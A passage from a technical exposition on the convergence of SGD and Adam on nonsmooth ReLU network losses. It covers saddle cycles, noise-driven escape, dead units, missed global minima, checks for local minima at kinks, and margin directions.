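The origin is not a minimum, because f(−t, −t) = (√2 − 3)t is negative for every t > 0. It is Clarke critical because the gradient is (1, −1) at points on the positive x-axis and (−1, 1) on the positive y-axis, and these two vectors average to zero. Everywhere else, all subgradients have length at least 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

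With a constant step size γ and no noise, gradient descent can alternate between two points forever:

- From (γ, 0), the gradient is (1, −1), so the next point is (0, γ).
- From (0, γ), the gradient is (−1, 1), so the next point is (γ, 0).

The cycle is as large as the step size. If the step size shrinks slowly, the cycle shrinks with it and the iterates converge to the origin. They never enter the region where f is below f(0).

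The cycle also corrects small errors. If positions are measured in units of the step size and r is the distance of a point z from the origin, one step from near (1, 0) takes z to (0, 1) + (r − 1)z/r. A vertical error in z barely changes r, so to first order only a horizontal error remains after this step. Near (0, 1), that horizontal error does not change r to first order, so the next step removes it. Two steps therefore reduce an error of size h to order h².

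Noise must overcome this correction to break the cycle. Li and Hu use step sizes 1/(n + 100) and independent noise drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1/200. If the first point is within 0.00125 of (0.01, 0), the n-th iterate is always within 1.15/(n + 100) of the origin, so SGD converges there with probability 1. The same holds after every tilt shorter than 1/200, and for a modified function that has a global minimum. The noise has mean zero, a density and the same strength in every direction, so the conjecture of Davis and colleagues is false for bounded noise.

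Training can get trapped at this point only because the nearby gradients cancel. Near an isolated point that is not Clarke critical, all subgradients have a positive component along one fixed vector, so every step makes progress in the same direction. Chzhen and Schechtman use this fact to rule out convergence to such points, but their argument doesn't apply here because no such vector exists when the gradients cancel.

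Gaussian noise breaks the cycle because it can be arbitrarily large. Li and Hu prove that, for every locally Lipschitz definable loss, SGD with independent Gaussian noise has probability zero of converging to any given point where 0 is not a limiting subgradient. The noise must act in every direction, and the step sizes must be proportional to (n + n₀)^(−α) with 1/2 < α ≤ 1. After almost every tilt of the loss, SGD avoids all sharply repulsive points. The theorem also covers Laplace and logistic noise.

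The proof magnifies the loss near the point until each step has length of order 1. If SGD converged to the point with positive probability, the loss would settle, and its average fall per magnified step would be zero. But for some a > 0, every Fréchet subgradient near the point has length at least a, and this bound carries over to the magnified losses. On any loss with this bound, Gaussian noise drives the iterates to infinity, so their positions cannot have a stationary distribution. The magnified picture can remain statistically the same from step to step only if the loss has a constant slope of at least a in some direction. The expected fall is then at least a² per step, which contradicts the average of zero.

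In simulations of 20,000 steps, Li and Hu gave four types of noise the same standard deviation, 0.15 in each coordinate. Runs with Gaussian, logistic and Laplace noise escaped from a disc of radius 0.05 around the origin, except for some Gaussian runs that were still inside it at the end. With uniform noise, the iterates stayed close to the origin, even though the noise was drawn from a disc of radius 0.3, sixty times the radius in the theorem.

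Li and Hu built this function for the purpose, and it is not the loss of a network. But their Gaussian theorem doesn't cover ordinary SGD either. For fixed parameters, batches from a finite dataset produce only finitely many gradients, so the noise is bounded and has no density. It is unknown whether a similar cycle can trap SGD on a real network loss. It is also unknown whether active strict saddles are avoided without weak convexity or regularity, even with Gaussian noise.

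### Dead units and flat regions

Even with minibatch noise, SGD does not change the incoming or outgoing weights of a dead unit, one that is off on every training example, because their gradient is zero on every batch. In the one-parameter network, this happens for every b below −1. A dead unit in a deeper layer may recover if earlier layers change its inputs, but a first-layer unit cannot. Weight decay doesn't revive it either if the incoming weights and the bias shrink by the same factor, because the pre-activation then keeps its sign.

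We learn little about such regions from the results for almost every tilt, because training uses the untilted loss. A dead unit's weights can vary freely without changing that loss, whereas a loss has only finitely many critical points after a generic tilt. In the one-parameter network, any nonzero tilt would give the flat region a slope.

Dead units also create local minima. Suppose a small network is at a local minimum, and a unit is added whose pre-activation is below zero by at least some fixed margin on all possible inputs. Small changes to the unit's weights leave it off, so the larger network is also at a local minimum, with the same loss. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) uses this construction to show that the loss landscape of a wide network contains a hierarchy of local minima with different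 losses, which come from local minima of narrower networks.

A local minimum can also lie on a kink even when no unit is dead. At b = 0 in the one-parameter network, the unit is on for input 1, and the loss rises on both sides. A run that settles there ends with a loss of 14.33, about 10% above the global minimum of 13.

### When SGD and Adam miss the global minimum

Earlier work had shown that training a ReLU network can miss the global minimum with positive probability. Jentzen and Riekert prove that for networks with one hidden layer, this probability tends to 1 as the width grows. The result covers SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam, under these assumptions:

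- The loss is the expected squared error over inputs that fill a cube, with a continuous density that is positive inside it.
- The target is a continuous function that no network of the given width can represent exactly.
- The initial first-layer weights and biases are independent, with the same density up to a scale factor that may depend on the width. That density is positive near zero.

The reason is again dead units. Each unit has a fixed probability p of starting out dead, meaning off on the whole cube, so at least one of N units starts dead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A dead unit never recovers, and a network that contains one cannot get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, because using that unit would lower the loss further.

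For a single input between 0 and 1 and standard normal weights and biases, p is 3/8, so a network with ten hidden units has at least one dead unit with probability 99.1%. But p falls quickly as the number of inputs grows, and with 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, it is below 10⁻¹⁹ by a Chernoff bound. The theorem still holds, but dead units become likely only in networks far wider than any real one. Real data do not fill a cube, so units can be dead on a training set more often than this figure suggests.

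Hannibal, Jentzen and Do (2024) extend the result to deep ReLU networks and finite datasets in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. The probability of missing the global minimum tends to 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. Depth matters because the network's output is constant if every unit in any one hidden layer outputs zero. This happens when all the weights and biases entering a layer after the first are negative, since the layer's inputs are never negative. In a layer of two units that follows another layer of two, this has probability 1/64 with symmetric initial weights. With hundreds of such layers, it is likely to happen in at least one.

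The theorem assumes that the lowest possible loss is above zero, with probability tending to 1 as the network grows. The training inputs are all distinct, and a wide enough ReLU network can fit any finite set of distinct inputs exactly, so the dataset must grow with the width. This excludes heavily overparameterised networks, for which other papers prove that SGD reaches a global minimum with high probability.

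Both papers stress that training may miss the global minimum and still reach a loss close to the lowest possible. Jentzen and Riekert cite proofs of this in simplified settings, such as networks with one input where training changes only the biases. In a wide network, one dead unit among thousands may make almost no difference to the loss.

### Two units without bad minima

Some networks have no poor local minima, apart from any where a unit's weight vector is zero. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* studies gradient flow with Gaussian inputs and a target that is the sum of two ReLU units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. The paper proves that every critical point with both trained weight vectors nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle from which the loss curves downwards in some direction. This helps to explain why the flow converges to the target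 from almost every starting point, as an earlier section described.

When the initial weights are small, the flow first approaches one of these saddles. Both units turn towards the bisector of the two target vectors, because at first each responds mainly to the target's average direction. The units grow until their combined length is about 1.51 (for perpendicular target vectors). The small difference between them then grows, and each turns towards a different target vector. So a long plateau in the loss can be due to a saddle rather than a local minimum.

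Under these assumptions, a unit with nonzero weights cannot be dead. It has no bias and the Gaussian inputs point in all directions, so it is on for half of all inputs. Averaging the loss over these inputs also smooths out its kinks, except where a weight vector is zero.

### Checking whether a kink is a local minimum

It can be hard to tell whether a trained network's parameters are at a local minimum. At a smooth point, a nonzero gradient rules this out. But if the parameters lie on K kink surfaces with linearly independent normals, 2^K cells meet there (more than a billion for K = 30), each with its own gradient, and the loss might decrease in only one of them.

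For networks with one hidden layer, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) found a way to avoid checking every cell. To first order, the change in loss is a sum of separate contributions from the hidden units, so their algorithm can test the units one at a time. If these tests are inconclusive, it examines the second-order terms, where the work can grow exponentially, but only with the number of remaining inequality constraints. The algorithm either returns a direction in which the loss falls or certifies the point as a local minimum or a second-order stationary point.

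Tian and So (2023) proved that testing a first-order approximate form of stationarity is co-NP-hard for piecewise linear functions, so no polynomial-time test works in general unless P = NP. They also gave a practical test for networks with one hidden layer. Under a condition on the kinks, this test can start from a point that is only near a stationary one, which is useful because gradient descent usually zigzags around a kink instead of landing on it.

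### When the weights grow without bound

In classification with the logistic loss, the weights may never settle at a point. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output lowers the loss further, so the weights can grow without bound. One can still ask which direction they approach.

The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^p for some fixed p. A ReLU network with p layers and no biases is an example. For labels y_i of 1 or −1, its normalised margin is

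min_i y_i·f_θ(x_i) / ‖θ‖^p

The margin depends only on the direction of the weights θ, and it is positive when the network classifies every example correctly. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) studied SGD late in training, when the margin is already positive. According to Chzhen and Schechtman's summary of the result, SGD converges to the critical points of a conservative field associated with the margin. Only the direction of the weights converges, since their length grows without limit.

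The parameters (w, b, g) of Nguyen and colleagues' small classifier approach such a direction, (2, 0, −1). The classifier is homogeneous with p = 1. In this direction its outputs are 1, −1 and 1, so the normalised margin is 1/√5, the largest possible.

A critical direction need not have the largest margin, though. Suppose a network with two hidden units and no biases is trained on two inputs of length 1 that are 150° apart and both have label 1. The best solution uses one unit for each input and has a normalised margin of 0.25. If one unit is dead, with all its weights zero, the other must fit both inputs, and the largest possible margin is 0.13. That direction is still critical for the whole network, because the gradient of the margin with respect to the dead unit's weights is zero.
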